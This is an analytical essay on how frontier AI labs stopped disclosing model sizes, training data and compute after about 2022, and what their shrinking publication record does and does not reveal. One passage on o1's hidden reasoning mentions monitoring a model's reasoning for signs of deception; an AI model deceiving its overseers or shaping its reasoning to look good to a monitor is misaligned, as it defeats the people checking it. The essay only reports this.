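# What AI labs' shrinking publication record reveals about their internal progress

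## What could outsiders once learn from the labs' papers?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies whose AI models are among the most capable. Until about 2022, the leading labs described their models in public research papers. A typical paper gave the model's size, the sources and amount of its training text, and the settings of the training run. A reader with technical training could copy parts of the work and estimate how much computation it had taken. Since then, the labs have withheld most of these details, although they still publish safety work, scientific results and documents about how their models behave.

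### How developers build a language model

A language model predicts text by taking in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computing how probable each possible next token is. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections between them. The strengths of those connections are the model's parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The network's architecture is the number of layers, their width and the way information passes from one to the next.

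The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and clean it, for instance by removing duplicates. In pretraining, the network predicts this text token by token. When a prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the right token a little more probable next time. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the solution to a math problem.

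Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less computation, or more capability from the same computation. A lab can also get a better model by buying more chips and changing nothing else. For several years, the labs' papers reported both figures an outsider needs to tell the two apart, which are the model's performance and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it).

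### Three papers from the open period

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most of today's leading models. Its eight authors, nearly all at Google, designed it for machine translation. Earlier systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. The Transformer relies on an operation called attention, in which the network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. Chips can do this for all the tokens in a training sentence at once.

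"Attention Is All You Need" gave enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the Transformer: the number and width of the layers, the public dataset of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, the eight NVIDIA chips, the three and a half days of training for the larger model, and the formula for the learning rate. It also listed translation quality and training compute in a single table, where readers could see algorithmic progress. The best earlier system for English to German scored 26.36 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, and took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, some 23 times fewer. That comparison somewhat overstates the Transformer's advantage, because the earlier record belonged to an ensemble of several models. Compared with the best earlier single model, the smaller Transformer took about a sixth as many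 operations to train and still scored higher.

Other researchers quickly adopted the design. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) already lists BERT, a widely used model for language tasks, along with versions for image generation and question answering. Google's competitor OpenAI built its GPT series on the same design.

GPT-3, the third model in that series, came with an even fuller account. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and 300 billion tokens of training text. They described how they had filtered 45 terabytes of web pages down to 570 gigabytes. Those pages made up 60% of the training mix, pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22%, and the rest came from books and Wikipedia. They also admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the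 model to fix it was too expensive. OpenAI did not release the trained parameters, but the paper's appendices list the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the batch sizes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) dates the secrecy about training procedures to GPT-3, which is right for the parameters but not for these settings.

OpenAI relied on its own experiments to decide how to divide its computation between a larger model and more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, datasets and compute grow, and that most of any extra compute should go into model size. With ten times the compute, its results implied a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. This split was wrong, but competitors followed it. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters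 and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, while the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG was trained on 270 billion.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the division by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their three methods fitted the results to the formula

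L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the text grows. With a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other, so the best choice balances the two. All three methods put that balance near equal growth: twice the parameters call for about twice the tokens. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the rule, against one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher.

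Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

Because both sides had published their methods, outsiders could also examine why the earlier result was off. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the schedule for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. A model's loss partway through a long schedule is worse than it would be if the schedule ended there, so short runs looked less useful than they are. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points to the OpenAI team's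 parameter counts, which left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the DeepMind data and used them to test the estimates published in *Chinchilla*.

### How much computation did GPT-3 take?

A rule of thumb lets an outsider work out training compute from two numbers. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The algorithm then works backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, at about twice the cost, which adds four. Training compute is therefore roughly

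C = 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues used a slightly more exact parameter count in an appendix and got 3.14 × 10²³. The rule tends to give a slightly low figure because it ignores part of the attention operation. For Gopher it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimate 5.76 × 10²³. An error of about an eighth matters little when one generation of models can take ten times the compute of the last.

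Estimating training compute requires both the parameter count and the token count. If OpenAI had disclosed only GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, readers would have had to guess the ratio of tokens to parameters. GPT-3's actual ratio gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, but the Chinchilla ratio of 20 gives 3.7 × 10²⁴, nearly twelve times as much. The token count alone would narrow the estimate even less. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, all on 300 billion tokens, and the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest.

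Outsiders could also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the training time. This works for the Transformer, because "Attention Is All You Need" gives the chips used and the days of training. It does not work for GPT-3, because "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" names the type of chip but gives neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. Readers could check that paper's compute total only from the parameter and token counts, and OpenAI disclosed neither count for GPT-4 in 2023.

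### Why companies published

The most obvious reason companies published this information was to recruit researchers. Most people who could do the work had trained at universities, where a career depends on publications, and they wanted to keep publishing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), in a report on publication norms, described papers at recognized venues as key to advancement in companies as well as in universities. Companies had many such people to recruit. Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, reports that about 70% of people with a PhD in AI now take jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier.

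Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, heard much the same in interviews with twelve machine-learning researchers. They understood that companies let staff publish in order to attract other researchers and to look as though they were at the cutting edge. One complained that "the big academic conferences now look almost like industry fairs." Silence had a price, too: researchers often took Apple's lack of publications as a sign that its machine-learning program had not got very far. (That inference was reasonable in 2016. It would be a bad mistake today.)

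Companies did gain prestige from publishing. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) found that corporate AI papers consistently had more impact than academic ones over roughly the preceding decade. Companies also got ideas from close ties with universities, a motive that *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) draws from earlier studies. And some people in industry believed in open science. Houssard quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who insisted in May 2024 that research counts as science only if others can read, check and reproduce it. OpenAI had promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish.

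### From a finding to a paper

Papers reach readers as preprints and through peer-reviewed conferences. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the website arXiv, before or without peer review, and it can be online within days. Peer review in machine learning happens mainly at annual conferences, the largest being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Under the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors submit without their names, anonymous reviewers assess the work, the authors reply and senior reviewers decide. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, about a quarter, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions should include enough information to reproduce the results, but need not include code, according to the handbook. Authors may also post preprints of their submissions, so the preprint usually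 comes first. The Transformer, GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers all appeared as preprints six to eight months before their presentation at NeurIPS.

Most of what can mislead an outside reader happens before a paper is published. A team usually makes a discovery after failed experiments but tends to write up only the ones that worked, so readers see the gain without the effort behind it. The company then reviews the draft. A few of the industry researchers whom Work interviewed said that a corporate setting could slow publication but not prohibit it. These interviews are weak evidence about any particular lab, because they covered twelve people who had recommended one another and were describing 2016. If a company does block papers, it has most reason to block the commercially valuable ones, so the papers it publishes make the lab look weaker than it is.

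Publication delays can also mislead readers, because the date on a preprint shows when it was released, not when the discovery was made. If every paper comes out eight months after the discovery, readers still see the true pace of progress, but eight months late. A growing delay makes progress look slower than it is, and a company that releases a backlog of papers at once appears to make a burst of progress that never happened.

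The last step is choosing what to include in the paper. Even in the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues identified two of their sources only as "Books1" and "Books2", which together made up 16% of the training mix. Commercial caution can also extend well beyond the core technology. An interviewee in *Going public* (2023), a study of how commercial AI labs involve the public in their work, thought that publishing even the details of how labs do this might give away intellectual property.

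Despite these distortions, papers were one of the few ways outsiders could notice that progress had sped up. Anyone can test a released model, but the score does not show whether better methods or more chips produced it. Figures published over many years could at least show how fast the use of computing power was growing. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) charted the training compute of 121 milestone systems by publication date, going back to 1952. Growth in compute accelerated around 2010, and in late 2015 a separate line of models appeared that used about a hundred times more. Detecting a similar acceleration in methods requires the same figures plus a measure of each model's performance, but the compute figures became hard to get after 2022.

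## How did the labs stop describing their models?

OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam.

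Outsiders could still learn a lot about how OpenAI had made GPT-2. The announcement gave the model's size, 1.5 billion parameters, and explained how OpenAI had built the dataset, which held 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. OpenAI expected some researchers to reproduce the model and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. Students at Brown University soon published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one.

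OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, recount. A version with 124 million parameters came out in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. During those nine months the company watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some talk of spam and phishing but nobody writing code for it, and the people doing the talking mostly had little technical skill. (Solaiman and colleagues note that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, would have been much harder to spot.)

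In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI also repeated a forecast from its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future." For a while this looked wrong, at least for papers, because OpenAI described GPT-3 in great detail a year later, though it didn't release the trained parameters.

### GPT-4 and the end of the detailed paper

Google was still publishing the important numbers in April 2022, when it described PaLM. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, lists PaLM's 540 billion parameters, its 780 billion tokens of training text, the kinds of text and half a dozen changes to the standard Transformer. Google did not let anyone download PaLM, but a reader could put the parameter and token counts into the rule from the previous section and get 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train PaLM, eight times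 as many as for GPT-3.

No such calculation was possible for GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company declined to give:

- the architecture, including the size of the model
- the hardware
- the training compute
- how it had constructed the dataset
- the training method
- anything "similar"

In the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for withholding details about the model. The report briefly describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model that OpenAI pretrained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of the report consists of test scores, and it also includes a long system card on risks and safeguards.

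The report does contain one piece of real technical evidence, and OpenAI presented it in a way that hid the scale. The company had trained smaller models with the same methods, using 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted their losses to the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the training compute, c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, and a and b are constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. That is an impressive result, because it means OpenAI could tell how well an expensive run would go before paying for it. But the company drew the graph with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so readers could see that the prediction had worked without learning how many operations "1" stood for. They could not work out the loss on a public dataset either, since OpenAI had measured it on the company's own internal code. (It used the same kind of measure when it published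 loss figures in November 2026.)

OpenAI promised to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but this would not have helped the general reader.

### Competition or safety?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the secrecy was mainly meant to stop rivals from quickly copying the model. Safety would become a reason later, he said, when models could easily do serious harm. He ranked the two reasons the same way in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent's interview with him for The Verge, and said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that giving AI away made no sense if it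 was going to become extremely powerful.

Some people suspected a legal motive as well. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and a lot of that text is copyrighted. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. Sutskever told Vincent that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

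Critics objected mostly on safety grounds. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI argued that nobody can tell where a model will fail without knowing its training data, and compared such a model to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to withhold details but called the secrecy a bad precedent, since outside researchers could not suggest fixes for a model they knew nothing about. Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to a company making the decision alone. Sutskever conceded that more people studying the models would be useful, and said OpenAI had given certain research institutions access.

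In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but would not let people use it, whereas in 2023 it let anyone with a subscription use GPT-4 but would not describe it. Fear of misuse by ordinary users cannot explain the later policy. Secrecy could still be defended on safety grounds, because someone who copied OpenAI's methods could build an equally powerful model without safeguards, but Sutskever himself described that as a future risk. Björkegren reports that other observers noticed companies becoming secretive just as their models became commercially valuable.

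The motive for secrecy affects what outsiders can learn about a lab's progress. A lab worried about misuse would hide whatever is most dangerous. If its concern were rivals, it would hide whatever works best, which would conceal algorithmic progress in particular.

### Google and Anthropic

Google changed its practice in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. Its report on PaLM 2 withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture, and disclosed only that the largest version was smaller than PaLM and had taken more compute to train. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what ten developers disclose, gave PaLM 2 and GPT-4 the same scores for data (20%) and compute (14%).

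Google's *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), published in December, was longer but no more useful for estimating compute. It gives parameter counts only for the two smallest versions, which have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters and run on phones and similar devices. It describes Ultra, the largest version, as a Transformer with some named improvements, trained on a "large fleet" of Google's own chips in several data centers.

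Google did explain how it had chosen the amount of text for the largest models, which was to follow the method in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute rule becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

This is not enough to estimate how much computation the training took. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and one with a trillion would need 1.2 × 10²⁶, a hundred times as many, and Google did not indicate which was closer to the actual figure.

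The Gemini Team was much more open about breakdowns. It reported that faulty hardware was likely to silently corrupt the calculations every week or two, and that keeping spare copies of the model in memory had raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97%. Google was still publishing its engineering, but no longer the numbers that would let anyone else compare its methods with its spending.

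Disclosure increased in some respects during this period. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies' average score on the index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, as companies disclosed new information in reports they prepared for it. But the score covers many subjects, and a company can do well on some of them without disclosing how it trains a model. In the 2023 edition, developers averaged 59% for information about distribution and 17% for compute.

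By early 2024 the caution had spread from reports about particular models to research papers in general. In the Semafor news article *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) wrote that leading companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. He dated the change to ChatGPT, which had turned research into a race for customers. When he asked the head of one major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

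Anthropic had a more definite policy. The company told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but withheld its findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. This makes its publication list a poor guide to its progress, because the number of papers could rise or fall regardless of how much its training methods improved. Anthropic also decides which findings count as safety and which as capabilities, and a method that makes a model follow instructions better could reasonably count as either.

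### Hiding the reasoning as well

When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it began to withhold part of what the model wrote. Before answering a question, o1 produces a long chain of reasoning in which it tries approaches and corrects mistakes. Users saw only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that it had taught the model to reason this way with reinforcement learning, but did not explain the training method in any detail. It also published graphs in which accuracy on a math exam rose with more training and with more time to think, without marking the amounts of compute on the axes.

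OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the raw reasoning. One was to make the product more pleasant to use. The company also wanted to check the reasoning for signs of deception, which works only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look good. Reasoning left untrained in this way may contain things a company would rather not show to customers. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage.

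The competitive reason is that a rival that collected enough chains of reasoning could train its own model to imitate the steps and get much of the benefit without discovering the method. From earlier models, rivals could collect only answers. The monitoring argument justifies hiding the text from customers, but not from independent researchers, who might have helped with the monitoring. The secrecy protected OpenAI's lead for only a few months before others published comparable methods.

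### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, citing seven current and former research scientists. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One scientist still at the lab said they could not imagine it publishing something like the Transformer paper today.

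ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind acknowledged the change in policy but said it still shared a lot of research with the academic world. That acknowledgment makes the story more credible than it would be with seven anonymous sources alone. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and began to put products ahead of research. Some scientists left because of it. One described being unable to publish as "a career killer", which is unsurprising given how much companies had relied on publication to recruit scientists.

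A six-month embargo does not hide the pace of progress, because the delay is constant. Papers that are never published are a bigger problem, because nobody outside the labs can count them.

DeepMind's choice of what to block could also mislead readers. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Gemini look bad next to other models. As a result, DeepMind's methods look worse than they are and its models look better. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, apparently to avoid seeming hostile. Outsiders who read the published papers get a biased sample and have no obvious way to correct for it.

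### Meta closes, then partly reopens

Meta was the big exception for about three years. On February 24, 2023, three weeks before GPT-4, it announced a language model called Llama, published code and training details, and offered the parameters to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the parameters within about a week. Meta first tried to have the copies taken down, but that July it let anyone download Llama 2. On the transparency index, Llama 2 scored 57% for compute, compared with 14% each for GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Albergotti called Meta "the lone outlier" in early 2024.

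The exception ended on April 8, 2026, with Meta's Muse Spark. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta claimed that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, with less than a tenth of the training compute. If so, Meta made a lot of algorithmic progress in about a year. But it attributed the gain only to changes in architecture, optimization and data selection, which cover nearly everything a lab could change, and published nothing that would let outsiders check the figure.

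Meta said at the time that it hoped to open future versions (Quartz, 2026), and it has partly done so. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a license that lets people use and modify it freely (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the architecture and gives the parameter count as 29.6 billion, but NVIDIA's page for trying out the model lists the names and sizes of the datasets as undisclosed. By November Meta also had a much larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, according to LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Meta still offers Muse Wonder, introduced in October, only through its own service.

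Open weights are a partial disclosure. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and inspect its layers, so there is little point in hiding them. But the files do not record how many tokens the developer trained on, and the compute rule cannot be applied without that number. Early Llama releases came with much of this information in writing, but Muse Glimmer did not.

### What the labs disclosed in September 2026

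Labs' documents about new models have grown very long, but they now describe training only briefly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, but its section on training takes up less than one. That section describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by post-training to match Anthropic's published principles for Claude. It gives no parameter count, architecture or compute. *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists the same omissions for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

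OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) has three short paragraphs under "Model Data and Training", one of which is about how to read the test scores. In the paragraph on reinforcement learning, OpenAI says that models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. It described o1 in nearly the same words in 2024, so the paragraph doesn't show what the company has learned since then about training reasoning models.

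Google has disclosed slightly more about architecture. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro identified the model as a mixture of experts, a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters to process each token, but did not give the number of parameters.

The table compares what readers could learn from the documents described above.

| Model | Parameters | Architecture | Training data | Training compute |
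|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (April 2022) | 540 billion | In detail | 780 billion tokens, with kinds of source | About 2.5 × 10²⁴, from the two counts |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | No | "Transformer-style" | Kinds of source only | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | No | In outline | Kinds of source only | No |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | No | No | Kinds of source; over 10 trillion tokens | Only relative to Llama 4 Maverick |
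| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | No | No | Kinds of source only | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No | No | Kinds of source; over 10 trillion tokens of text | No |

The token figures for Muse Spark and GPT-6 Astra come from a new kind of document, a summary of training content on a standard form under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes details that are not in the system card. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as one source and dates the newest data to August 6, 2026, four weeks before the release. It also discloses that it generated some of the training data with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and with unnamed specialized models.

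Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is vaguer. Meta used the same description for text, for images and video, and for audio. In the part of the form for the most important websites it had crawled, Meta referred readers to a help page for developers.

Even a company that fills in the form carefully reveals little about scale. The form has three boxes for the amount of training text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM would all have fallen in the middle box, although Chinchilla used nearly five times as much text as GPT-3. OpenAI and Meta both ticked the top box, which has no upper limit.

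## How far has the number of papers fallen?

When people complain that a lab "publishes less", they may mean that it puts out fewer papers, that its papers make up a smaller share of the field's output, or that each paper discloses less. Industry's share of conference papers has clearly fallen, but the evidence that the number of papers labs publish has fallen is much weaker. Labs' documents about their own models contain much less technical detail than they did in 2020, though disclosure has gone up in some kinds of document.

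Google's decline at the ICML conference looks small or large depending on the measure. *Google at ICML 2025* (Google Research, 2025) reports over 140 papers, and *Google at ICML 2026* (Google Research, 2026) reports over 130, a drop of about 7%. Even this drop may only reflect how Google counted its papers, since it listed six position papers and four journal papers separately in 2026. But the number of papers the conference accepted doubled, from 3,260 in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*, to 6,552 in 2026 (ICML, 2026). Google's share therefore fell from about 4.3% to 2.0%.

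Google's share of ICML papers more than halved in a year, which could be cited as evidence that it had gone quiet, while its 130 new papers could be cited as evidence of the opposite. Neither figure measures what the papers disclose. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists one paper on generating chess puzzles and another on selecting data for pretraining, and a simple count gives them equal weight.

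### Industry's share of conference papers

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) tracks industry's share over a longer period. It covers all 56,800 papers from the main tracks of five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) between 2014 and 2024. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify papers with at least one author working in industry. They checked 160 randomly chosen papers by hand and found that the model had classified the affiliations correctly in about 96% of them.

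The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since. The number of such papers may still have grown, because the five conferences published 3,620 papers in 2018, 6,616 in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. Coakley and colleagues conclude from the declining share that companies now publish fewer papers, but for that to be true, the share would have to have fallen by more than 45% since 2021, or more than 70% since 2018. If 30% of the papers in 2021 had an industry author, for example, the share in 2024 would have to be below 16.5%. The share may have fallen that far, but a "notable decline" isn't enough to show that it did.

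The "industry" category also covers every kind of company and includes university papers with even one industry author. So OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could change their publishing habits completely without changing the total much.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked at funding instead of employers. They identified the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using the papers' acknowledgments. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, but only 9% in 2022. The researchers counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company, so these figures cover far more than the Big Tech firms in the title.

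This method probably misses much of companies' own research, because researchers who work for a company may see no reason to thank it for funding. Acknowledgments are probably better at revealing companies' grants to universities. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound for similar reasons. Their database also did not cover NeurIPS. They warn that the drop after 2020 may mean only that companies had begun to publish through their own channels.

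In both studies, industry's share had stopped rising by 2021 at the latest, when the labs were still fairly open. The secrecy that began with GPT-4 in 2023 therefore can't have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it. Industry's share fell partly because the field grew. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 18% more papers in 2022 than in 2020, so a company that kept its output constant would have lost share every year.

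### Counting papers lab by lab

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, did count papers by organization. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. About 2,500 came from the companies and 6,900 from the universities. (The study tabulates safety papers separately, and these totals include them.)

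Papers often have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the companies' output was very uneven.

| Company | Papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
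| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

Google published nearly eight times as many papers as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Those two companies never published many papers, even when they described their models in full. A large fall in the number of papers from frontier labs would therefore have to come mostly from Google.

The figures for the other companies are less reliable. Strauss and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, which contained no papers from Anthropic. They added the research listed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including research blog posts, but did not do this for Meta, so its 64 papers are almost certainly an undercount. Their data also seem to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. That paper alone has about 13,000 citations, while they found a total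 of 17,709 for OpenAI.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suspect that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons, which fits the embargo its researchers described in 2025, and that its staff were busier with products. But in the same data, output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial product like Gemini to protect. The field as a whole was not shrinking, since the five conferences in Coakley's study published 36% more papers in 2024 than in 2023.

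More likely, the universities' counts fell because OpenAlex had not yet recorded all the recent papers or had not matched them to the right institutions. The same gaps would make Google's output look smaller. Google's count fell more steeply than the universities', so some of its decline may well be real, but these data can't show how much.

Nobody seems to have published a count for 2025 or 2026 that uses the same method for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies' own announcements are a poor substitute. Google Research reported over 175 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, or about 3.3% of the 5,290 papers in the fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025). That figure combines DeepMind with the rest of Google. It also counts a paper in full even when a single Google researcher worked with a large group of outsiders, so it is not comparable with the fractional counts in the table.

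Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, came closer. They took the authors' affiliations for every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper from OpenReview, the public website that handles submissions. Their article names the leading cities and institutions but gives no paper counts for the labs. It does note that many leading authors now hold a university post and a job at an AI lab at the same time, which would complicate any such count. A professor who spends one day a week at a lab and lists both employers could add a whole university group's papers to the lab's total.

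The data for a proper count is public, and the work would not be especially hard. Someone would have to decide how to divide papers between employers, apply the same rule to every lab and conference, and go back at least to 2020. Until someone does this, claims about how many papers a particular frontier lab has stopped publishing rest on interviews and impressions.

### The startups that never published

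In July 2026 John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research itself at Stanford University, and his colleagues posted a preprint with much starker numbers. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces Celina Zhao's account of it for the journal Science. The team listed all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They then searched for articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author. In many sciences the first author does most of the work and the last author leads the group, so this was a way to find research in which the company played a major part.

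They found 2,077 publications, comprising 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The unicorns accounted for only about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone received nearly 40%, followed by the Chinese computer-vision company Megvii and by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

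These numbers are not evidence of a fall. Companies that have never published cannot have stopped, and many of the 317 presumably sell products built on other companies' models and have little research to report. The sample also excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft because they are publicly traded, although Google and Microsoft had by far the most papers in the count by Strauss and colleagues. OpenAI's share of the citations reflects the influence of its past papers. Because citations accumulate over many years, that share would stay high for a long time even if the company never published again. OpenAI had only eight prolific authors, but many of its employees work in sales, law or product development and would not be writing papers anywhere.

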